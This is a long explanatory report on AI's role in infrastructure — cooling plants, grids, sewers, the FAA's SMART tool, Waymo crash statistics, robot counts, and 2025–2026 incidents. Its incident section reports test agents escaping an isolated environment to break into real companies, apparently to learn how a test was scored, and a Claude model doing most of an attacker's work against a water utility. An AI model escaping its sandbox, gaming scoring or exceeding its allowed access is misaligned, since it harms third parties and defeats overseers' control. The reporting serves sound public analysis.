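In 2022, DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% from smaller trials at two commercial sites. Phaidra, co-founded by former DeepMind engineers, sells AI control for cooling plants. All these savings figures come from developers with a product or reputation to promote, and they measure energy use rather than how often the software chose a bad setting. A data centre is also an easier place to take the risk than a waterworks, because the company that saves the electricity also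 owns the servers that would overheat.

### Electricity and water

Power grid operators often use AI for forecasting. Britain's grid operator, for example, has used software from the non-profit Open Climate Fix to predict solar output over the next few hours, which helps engineers decide how much backup power to keep ready.

AI has more authority over some batteries. Tesla's Autobidder software, used at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia and elsewhere, forecasts prices and bids a battery's power into the electricity market. When the market operator accepts a bid, the battery charges or discharges without a person operating it. The owner chooses how much risk the software may take, and the equipment has its own limits. Revenue shows whether the software trades well, but it is little guide to what would happen if the same error affected many batteries at once.

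The electricity industry has also begun adopting language models to work with documents. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in 2024 that staff at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would use one to search technical records. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that California's grid operator planned to try generative AI on outage reports. In both cases a person reads the output before anyone changes how the equipment runs, but a summary that leaves out an important outage could still mislead an engineer.

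In South Bend, software has controlled valves in the sewers since 2012. Computing agents across the network trade spare pipe capacity with one another, and the valves open or close accordingly. The agents use an optimisation method, not language models. Xylem, which owns the supplier, says that the volume of sewage overflowing into the river fell by about 70%. The software may not account for the whole reduction, because rainfall varies and the city also did other work on its sewers. But the case shows that a city can let software operate valves across a wastewater network for years.

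### The FAA's traffic-management tool

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) at the three main airports around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 of its en-route centres, which manage high-altitude traffic (AVweb, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Air Space Intelligence, which had previously made software for airline dispatchers, built SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

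SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where air traffic will build up. It then suggests different routes or departure times. It uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI (Davis, 2026, *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*). It is meant to reduce delays, and FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that it isn't meant to improve safety.

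A SMART suggestion passes through several people before it affects a flight. Specialists in Washington review it and send it to the FAA's command centre in Virginia, which passes it to the local facility. Managers there can accept or reject it, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA says SMART cannot "take over control of an aircraft", according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. There is time for this review because SMART plans hours, days or even weeks ahead. Its companion system, Flow Management Data and Services, uses live aircraft positions, but the FAA says managers at the command centre will use it to adjust schedules and routes.

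The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights before the national expansion, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. In total, it helped save 30 hours of flying over 50 days, with fewer than four flights rerouted a day. The figures do not show how many suggestions managers rejected, or whether any they accepted made delays worse. A high rejection rate might mean that the tool was poor, while a rate near zero might mean that managers had stopped checking.

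More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA in October to suspend the initial rollout until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If that evaluation started with the launch, it had 40 days left when the FAA announced the expansion. Davis reports that officials say they tested the tool in phases and trained staff first, but AVweb notes that the November announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions.

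WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told WWNO he had little fear of the tool going rogue but doubted it would solve bigger problems such as the shortage of controllers. Blaze Media (2026) reports that the FAA says SMART did not cause the national ground stop of 13 November.

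### How researchers compare driverless cars with people

Driverless cars have far more authority than SMART, because they steer and brake without anyone approving the manoeuvre. Their safety record is also the best one to study, because companies in the United States must report crashes to the federal government, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, also publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver.

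In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They had to deal with a difference in reporting, because until 2025 companies reported even light scrapes, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents that happened during manual driving or on private property, and incidents that were not really crashes, which left 736 crashes. They read the company's description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't carry a well-known company's name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

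Those Waymo cars had travelled about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same areas and years, excluding motorways.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
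| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall result is strong, but there were too few cyclist crashes to show whether Waymo is better or worse than people in that category. The study also shows little about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

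The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, it was slightly higher than the human rate. Teoh and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to new cities or other companies.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that cause serious injury or death. With the larger mileage, the difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

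The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human rate chosen for comparison. The table gives the human rate in each of the two analyses, in injury crashes per million miles, excluding motorways.

| City | Human rate in the IIHS study | Human rate Waymo uses |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, which raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate by about 47%. This adjustment accounts for nearly all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because they often work in busy districts. This weighting and differences in which area counts as the city probably explain much of the fivefold gap in San Francisco.

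Waymo's safety advantage holds without these adjustments. Its injury crash rate across all its cities is 0.67 per million miles, 55% below the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that new cars full of sensors are being compared with ordinary traffic, which includes old cars. They say the figures mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly answers this objection. It found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo staff took part in the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

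A better reason for caution is that about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed crashes across all US operators and found that empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injured someone. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel out that benefit by adding traffic.

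### What the crash reports leave out

Waymo is the only US operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample before it stopped driverless operations in 2023, but nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate. Companies with good records have more reason to publish their mileage, so Waymo's record is probably not representative of the industry.

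Other driving software can be far less safe than Waymo's, so knowing that a vehicle is driverless tells us little about its safety. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 abilities tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. This does not contradict Waymo's results, because Autoware.Universe isn't a commercial taxi service.

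The operators also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it followed the operator's wording. At least 18 of 241 descriptions of crashes with a recorded injury did not mention the injury. Teoh and colleagues also had to work with descriptions that companies had partly or, in some cases, entirely blacked out. They reduced the problem by counting every crash in which separate data showed that an airbag had opened.

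Crash statistics also leave out failures that harm the transport system without a crash, such as a driverless car stopping in front of a fire station. Infobae cites Philip Koopman's criticism that companies can use overall safety figures as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The study, by Teoh and colleagues, was published more than 18 months after the last crash it covered. They want all operators to report mileage by month and location, and they say reading every crash description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

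### Why avoiding collisions is different from doing physical work

Waymo's record shows that a learned system can do a dangerous physical job better than the average person. This is important evidence against the view that AI should never control machines around people. But driving has an unusual advantage because a car should almost never touch anything except the road, so designers can treat nearly any contact as a failure and researchers can count the failures.

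When a robot closes a valve, too little force leaves water flowing and too much may break the stem. The right force depends on rust, wear and pressure inside the pipe, which a camera can't detect. Better obstacle detection would help the robot reach the valve without hitting a technician, but wouldn't help it determine when to stop turning.

There is also no obvious human error rate to compare with the robot's. Police forces have recorded car crashes for decades, but few companies record how often a technician leaves a valve slightly open. A robot in difficulty also may not be able to stop safely, as a car usually can. If it lets go of a half-closed valve, it may leave the plant in more danger than before.

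### Robots that watch

Most of the patrol robots now in use avoid this problem because they aren't used for physical work. Observer reports that Boston Dynamics' robot dogs, which cost up to $300,000 each, patrol data centres across the United States and look for anomalies. People decide how to respond, and the robots have no authority to use force.

This arrangement makes false alarms easier to correct. If a robot mistakes a shadow for an intruder, a guard can check the camera image before acting. But the guard may never learn of an intruder the robot misses. To judge whether the robots improve security, an owner would need to know how many real problems they detect and how many false alarms they raise, but the article gives neither figure.

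Observer presents "robots observe, humans decide" as a principle that developers and operators around the world have adopted independently. Its examples include a Dubai police robot that films crowds and a robot dog that British police are testing in armed sieges, where officers make all decisions about force. But it also mentions a robot that directs traffic at a junction in Wuhu, China, which is more than observing, even though drivers still control their cars. The article is an opinion piece and quotes no operator or regulator, so it is weak evidence that developers and operators everywhere follow the principle.

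The market for security robots is still small. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counted 3,100 search, rescue and security robots sold worldwide in 2024. About three-quarters of them were for security, according to its *Service robots see global growth boom*, which would be roughly 2,300 robots. The figures come from a sample, and the IFR strongly discourages comparing them between annual reports.

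### What the robot statistics count

Discussions of embodied AI often cite figures for industrial robots. The world's factories had about 5.1 million in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figures reported in *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Companies installed 603,000 robots that year, including 354,000 in China and 38,400 in the United States. European installations fell by 14% to 73,000. The IFR expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026.

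Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The table uses the 2025 figures from IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

| Place | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| United States | 323 |
| European Union | 240 |
| China | 193 |
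| World | 152 |

The IFR says the world figure rose, although its earlier edition gave a higher figure, 177, for 2024. It has presumably recalculated past years, so comparing the two editions would show a fall that may not have happened.

Like the 2024 figure, these statistics cover conventional industrial robots and do not show how many use general AI models. They also leave out power stations and waterworks, because robot density covers only manufacturing. A country's robot density therefore does not indicate how much of its infrastructure is controlled by AI.

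IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) adds that sales of professional service robots rose by 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025. The largest group, 117,000 robots, moved goods. These figures don't separate robots by AI model either, and the IFR is only now starting a separate survey of humanoid robots. Elsewhere, the IFR says that AI will become widespread in traditional industrial robots over the next five to ten years, and that general-purpose humanoids will not reach mass use in factories or homes in the near or medium term. The IFR's caution is more credible because a trade association would gain from exciting forecasts, but many of its members sell the conventional robots that humanoids might replace.

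### Whether language models control live equipment

The closest well-documented case is Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its driving software includes a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Other parts of the software combine the model's output with faster sensor data to plan the car's path, and a separate layer checks the plan. A model related to those behind chatbots therefore influences how a car moves on public streets, but it does not steer the car alone. This case also differs from a model that controls traffic lights, because the car uses the road network but does not run it.

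The language models at Diablo Canyon and in California's plans work with documents, and the cooling, sewer and air traffic systems use other kinds of model. None of these cases shows a language model changing pump levels or opening circuit breakers in a live plant. That could still be happening somewhere, because a handful of published examples can't show what thousands of utilities do, and a small water company could connect an agent to its SCADA software without telling anyone outside the company.

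Operators have good reasons to say little about the AI they use, since a public description of an agent's access to the pumps would help an attacker and might worry customers. Vendors have more reason to talk, but they tend to announce launches and savings rather than trials that a customer abandoned. They can also describe the same product as autonomous to a buyer who wants to save on staff and as an assistant to a regulator who asks about safety. Calling a product "AI" doesn't make clear what it can do, because the term covers both a demand forecast and an agent that can log in to the control system.

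Even an accurate list of installed systems would miss some of the influence of language models. An operator might ask a chatbot at what water level the pumps should start, then type the answer into the controls. An engineer might use a language model to write a controller's program, which then runs for years without the model. In both cases a person made the change, but an error in the model's output could still flood the road. To find out how widely language models affect these systems, a regulator would have to ask each plant which accounts can change a setting, what software uses those accounts, and where staff get the numbers they enter by hand.

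## What incident reports show

AI has helped people attack infrastructure, and AI agents have broken into real companies while their developers were testing them. But none of the cases people usually cite involves AI damaging a power grid or a waterworks. The most disruptive of them, a halt to flights across the United States, had nothing to do with AI as far as investigators can tell.

### The attempt on Monterrey's water utility

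Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. One victim was the utility that handles water and drainage for the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security later recovered materials from the attacker that showed heavy use of commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Gambit asked Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, to examine the attack on the utility.

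Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and that Claude then did most of the technical work. While surveying the network, Claude found a system that linked the office to the plant, identified it as a valuable target, and tried to get in but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's controls.

Dragos says the AI used known methods but did in hours what would traditionally take people days or weeks. This is the judgement of experienced investigators rather than a measurement, since nobody ran the same attack without AI for comparison.

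A more worrying finding for infrastructure is that the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. The model recognised on its own what it had found. Someone who breaks into a utility's office network to steal customer records may now learn that there is a route to the pump controls. They would still have to get into those controls and know which settings could cause harm, such as flooding a street.

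WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes Rahul Powar, chief executive of the security company Red Sift, who says that generative AI is lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". That may be nearly true for office networks, but it doesn't describe Monterrey well, where the attacker got far into the office network but not beyond it. Dragos, more cautiously, says that it has not seen attackers use AI to compromise or disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that some public discussion has amplified hype.

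Both companies sell security, so they benefit when utilities worry. Dragos also concludes that keeping attackers out will become less effective as a sole strategy, and that utilities need to monitor their plant networks too. This may be good advice, although keeping the attacker out worked at Monterrey.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. PLCs (programmable logic controllers) are small computers that run pumps, valves and other equipment. According to the advisory, unidentified attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States, mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

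According to the advisory, the attackers have been looking for poorly protected controllers, testing their tools, and reading and changing data on some devices. The agencies think the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt operations later. The advisory lists damaged equipment and injuries as possible consequences but reports no case of either. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

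Press coverage made the threat sound larger than the advisory did. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* says in its headline the attackers are hitting infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale". The advisory doesn't give the number of affected sites, so it can't support a claim about scale.

The agencies say that AI has dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write working tools for these attacks. This agrees with what Dragos found in Mexico, and the agencies may have evidence they cannot publish. But they do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or how much longer the work would have taken without it. In the Monterrey case, by contrast, investigators had hundreds of the attacker's files.

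The list of targeted models includes Siemens's safety controllers, which plants use to bring equipment to a safe state. An attacker who can reach the ordinary controls may also be able to reach a safety function that runs on a networked computer. This is a reason to keep some interlocks that contain no software, such as a float switch wired directly to the pump, because the attacker can't reach them over the network.

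### Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The worst publicly described effects in the state were in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the attackers shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant, which left the town with only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use less water. According to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours.

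Other towns were less severely affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Plymouth lost communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept operating them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services running, although Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency. Investigators confirmed malicious activity in more than 30 systems, most of which did not lose their water supply.

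McLaughlin reports that the FBI confirmed attacks like the one in Minnesota at water and wastewater facilities in at least seven states. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) says that US intelligence agencies consider Iran the likely culprit, but by mid-August the government had not officially blamed anyone.

None of these reports mentions AI as part of the attack. McLaughlin does mention AI in other contexts, reporting that researchers are training AI agents to defend water systems and that Iran may have wanted to show it can cut off water to data centres. The attackers may have used AI without anyone discovering or reporting it, but McLaughlin reports that they targeted equipment without basic protection, so they would not have needed it. TechRadar mentions the Minnesota attack in its article on the Siemens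 advisory, which could easily lead readers to think that AI was involved in both.

The Minnesota incident is therefore best treated as a baseline. Attackers there stopped a town's water plant, possibly without AI. In Mexico, an attacker using two leading families of models failed to reach a water plant's controls. A water company that worries only about AI would neglect a danger it already faces. But if so many systems are this easy to enter, an attacker who uses AI to work faster could enter more of them.

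The case also supports the argument for manual fallback. Braham's tower held enough water to give the town time, and its workers knew how to run the pump. If the town had replaced those workers with an AI agent that operated through the same controls, it would have lost the agent along with the plant. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he has kept remote monitoring technology out of his system because securing it would take too much money, time and expertise. An AI agent that runs pumps remotely would need much the same connection as remote monitoring does.

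### Test agents that broke into real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The research organisation METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

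Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic had found a similar problem. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, and malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. Neither company reported physical damage.

Leo Simonovich, who leads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat these break-ins as near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Industries such as aviation study near misses because they are much more common than accidents. (Siemens Energy makes power equipment and is a separate company from the maker of the controllers in the August advisory.)

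Simonovich's argument rests partly on motive. Nobody told the agents to attack these companies, and the attacks were a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Such an agent could attack even a small water company with no enemies if it came across the company's network while pursuing something else. Simonovich also points out that the victims' systems were relatively sophisticated. Many waterworks would be easier to enter, as the Minnesota attack suggests.

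The comparison with a plant has weaknesses, though. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, so they were meant to break into computers, though not the ones they broke into. A pump agent meant to save electricity has a different task. The break-ins also didn't test any of a plant's protections, such as interlocks, spare tank capacity or an operator at the controls. Monterrey fits the term better, because a model there tried to reach a water utility's plant and something stopped it.

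Accidents may need less skill than sabotage. A person who wants to flood a street has to understand the pumps, but an agent that happens to get into a control system could cause a flood by changing a number it does not understand. The technical difficulty that has protected plants from deliberate attacks is therefore less reassuring about accidents. The July break-ins give no evidence about whether an agent would change anything.

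Simonovich supports his call for urgency by writing that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. He gives no source for either figure. Some of what happened at the laboratories fits his point about slow discovery, since in July Anthropic disclosed break-ins that had begun in April. But Braham had its water back in a couple of hours, long before investigators had established who was responsible. A plant that can run by hand can start restoring service before the company has finished cleaning up its computers.

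His advice is mostly conventional: limiting what each account can do, separating networks, saving copies of known safe settings and installing security updates faster. He also wants companies to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, but admits that almost none can afford to upgrade everything at once. An operator could follow most of this advice without accepting that the July break-ins were near misses for infrastructure.

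### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 pm on Friday 13 November 2026, radar and radio signals became unreliable at US air traffic control centres. The FAA stopped departures across the country until 8:15 pm. Travel Noire, citing Reuters, reports that the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers.

Three days earlier, the FAA had extended SMART, its AI tool for planning air traffic, to all 22 of its en-route centres. Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, pointed out the coincidence the same afternoon but said any connection was unclear. When a reporter also asked Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, about it, he replied, "We're looking at that." Tangermann warned that a model giving controllers false information could easily cause a disaster.

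IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford soon rejected the connection, saying on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". This was weak reassurance at the time, because investigators had not yet found the cause and the FAA had a reason to defend a tool it had just bought. The company that built SMART, which had even more reason to defend it, also denied any link.

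The technical evidence is much better. MeriTalk reports that the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its old equipment could handle. Investigators traced them to two sites, a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar station in Amarillo, Texas. When the contractor L3Harris blocked both, the network stabilised. If SMART had been producing the connection attempts, blocking two remote sites should not have stopped them.

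Bedford gave Congress a fuller account on 1 December. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports his description of the sequence:

1. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried to install a new router in El Dorado, failed and suspended the work.
2. On 13 November, the technician tried again, without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault.
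3. The fault kept the router from configuring itself properly, but the technician forced the installation through.
4. The router then sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network to the control centres.

These findings are preliminary and disputed. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate committee that the router was sound and the contractor had made the error. He has asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor's work and the FAA's oversight of it. Neither side says that AI played any part.

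The system also failed in a way that left people safe. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that 17 of the 22 centres had problems, but some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout. Controllers used them to land nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. Stopping departures kept the problem from growing, but thousands of flights were cancelled.

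This incident did not involve AI, but it showed both of the failures that people fear from AI. One installation overloaded equipment across the country, which is a cascading failure. The FAA then switched off a function on about 60 similar routers because they might all have had the same weakness. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that a router problem in 2009 led the FAA to adopt procedures for making such changes safely, and that Bedford no longer thinks they have been effective. A regulator that plans to manage AI updates through existing procedures for changing equipment should first check whether those procedures work. The incident also began with an upgrade, which complicates Simonovich's advice to update faster.

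SMART was cleared of causing the ground stop, but earlier concerns about it remain. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that House Democrats had requested an audit in October, saying that frontline staff had little input into the tool's development and limited training in its use. They also feared that it might invent safety-critical information. That concern applies more to a language model than to a predictive tool like SMART, but predictions can also be wrong. Mike O'Donnell, a former FAA official, said that someone must be able to verify what the tool produces.

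AI was also suspected of causing a separate failure that week, which disrupted Microsoft's email and workplace software for more than 24 hours on 12 and 13 November. Blaze Media reports that some people online tried to connect it to the ground stop. Microsoft traced the failure to a software defect from July that had gone unnoticed until traffic rose, and said that neither an attack nor AI agents had caused it. Microsoft sells AI agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but it also explained how the failure spread. As some servers stopped responding, their traffic went to the others, which became overloaded too.

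### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut

Driverless cars can also worsen an infrastructure failure they did not cause. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road or at junctions and held up other traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a queue formed, and some cars waited in the street for an answer. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

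The delay therefore came partly from a safeguard that many people in the debate want, which is for AI to refer decisions to a person when it is unsure. This works as long as the requests are spread out over time. Suppose a company has 500 cars, each of which requests help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. About four people can do that work. If a power cut raises the rate to 20 requests per car per hour, the company needs more than 80. It would have to keep the extra staff available for an event that may happen once every few years, or accept slow responses during the power cut.

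A water company could have the same problem if its AI agent asked for approval before making large changes at 200 pumping stations. On most days the requests would arrive one at a time, but a storm could trigger all 200 at once. Staff would have more time to respond than they do when a car is waiting in a junction and blocking traffic, because the stations have tanks. The company could also set the old controllers to take over if nobody answered.

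Waymo's critics can fairly cite the case as a problem that crash statistics leave out. But human drivers also cause jams when the lights fail, and counting the blocked streets does not show whether traffic would have moved better without the driverless cars. Waymo itself supplied the figure for junctions crossed, and it did not say how many cars got stuck.

### What a handful of cases can't say about frequency

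| Case | Cause | AI's role | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Unknown attacker | Did most of the technical work | None found; the attacker did not reach the controls |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Unknown attackers, apparently preparing | Wrote attack scripts, according to US agencies | None reported |
| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | Attackers whom US intelligence agencies link to Iran | None reported | One town's water plant offline for a few hours |
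| OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents, April to July 2026 | Agents acting outside their tests | Carried out the break-ins | None reported |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | Router installation | None found | Flights grounded for over four hours; aircraft in the air landed safely |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Substation fire | Cars waited for remote confirmation | Blocked streets |

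In this table, AI did the most in the cases with the least physical harm. But the table has only six cases, chosen because people argue about them rather than at random, so it can't show that AI is a minor danger to infrastructure or that attackers without AI are more effective.

The table also includes only cases that became public, and some kinds of incident are much more likely to become public than others. Researchers learned what AI did in Monterrey because they recovered the attacker's own files, which was unusually lucky. Without those files, investigators might have reported an ordinary break-in, and the table would have one fewer case involving AI. The reports on Minnesota don't mention AI, but nobody has published comparable evidence from that incident.

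Smaller accidents would be even easier to miss. Suppose AI agents caused ten minor floods at pumping stations in a year, and each had a 5% chance of reaching the news with AI named as the cause. The chance that none of them did would be 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the public record would probably show no floods caused by AI. Utilities would often have no legal duty to report such incidents, particularly errors that an interlock stopped.

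Other pressures can make AI incidents seem more common than they are. Because AI attracts attention, the ground stop was reported as an AI story before anyone knew the cause. Officials denied a link within a day, but Bedford did not explain the cause in detail until more than two weeks later. Readers can also mistake several reports of one event for separate incidents. Dragos, WaterWorld and OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) all describe the same intrusion in Monterrey. The OECD page belongs to a monitor that collects AI incidents from press articles, and its summary of the case is AI-generated. If the monitor lists twice as many incidents next year, the increase could reflect more attacks or more press coverage.

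Even a complete list of incidents would not give an incident rate without a total to divide by. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, by McLaughlin's count, but nobody has published how many let AI change a setting, or how many attackers tried to use AI and failed. Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers because they knew how many miles each had driven. For an AI agent at a waterworks, the equivalent would be a record of how many adjustments it made and which ones were wrong, including those that an interlock or an operator caught.

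## What surveys and forecasts show

Polls in the United States suggest that most people want a person to make the final decision when AI is involved in something important. None of the results described here comes from a question about AI controlling a power grid, a water supply or a transport network, though another pollster may have asked one. In one survey, executives report that physical AI is already common, but the survey also counts ordinary automation. A forecast that AI will shut down a country's infrastructure by 2028 comes from a press release that gives no method.

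### The closest questions about infrastructure

Some polls cover infrastructure but not AI. In *Public Perceptions on Securing Critical Infrastructure*, a Harris poll for the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, 85% of the public considered critical infrastructure a matter of life and death. Asked to pick the three sectors where a cyberattack would most affect their daily lives, 69% chose energy, 57% chose water and wastewater, and only 22% chose transportation. These answers show that people value the systems and worry about hackers, but not whether they would want AI to guard the systems or would see it as another way in for attackers.

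The closest study of AI in energy is British and qualitative. The energy regulator Ofgem commissioned interviews and discussions in June 2024 and published the results in *Understanding consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* (2024). According to Current±'s *Ofgem consults consumers on an AI enabled energy system*, participants thought AI in the sector was inevitable and broadly accepted it. Ofgem found that they understood little about AI and worried about privacy, jobs and whether it would understand their needs as customers.

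Whittaker's *Consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* reports 36 participants. A group that small can show the reasons people give for their opinions, but not how common each opinion is in the country. "AI in energy" also covers both balancing supply and demand on the network and answering questions about a bill. Someone who accepts AI for billing questions may not accept it for balancing the network.

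Evidence from the companies that run infrastructure is no stronger. In July 2026, Ofgem held a workshop with industry participants and AI experts on using AI in decisions about critical infrastructure, particularly investment. AMO's *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary for British meter operators, reports the conclusion that AI should support human decisions rather than replace them. But the workshop was not a survey, and companies have good reason to sound cautious in front of their regulator. Investment decisions, such as which substation to rebuild, are also made much more slowly than operating decisions, such as when to open a circuit breaker.

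### Physical tasks and chatbot tasks

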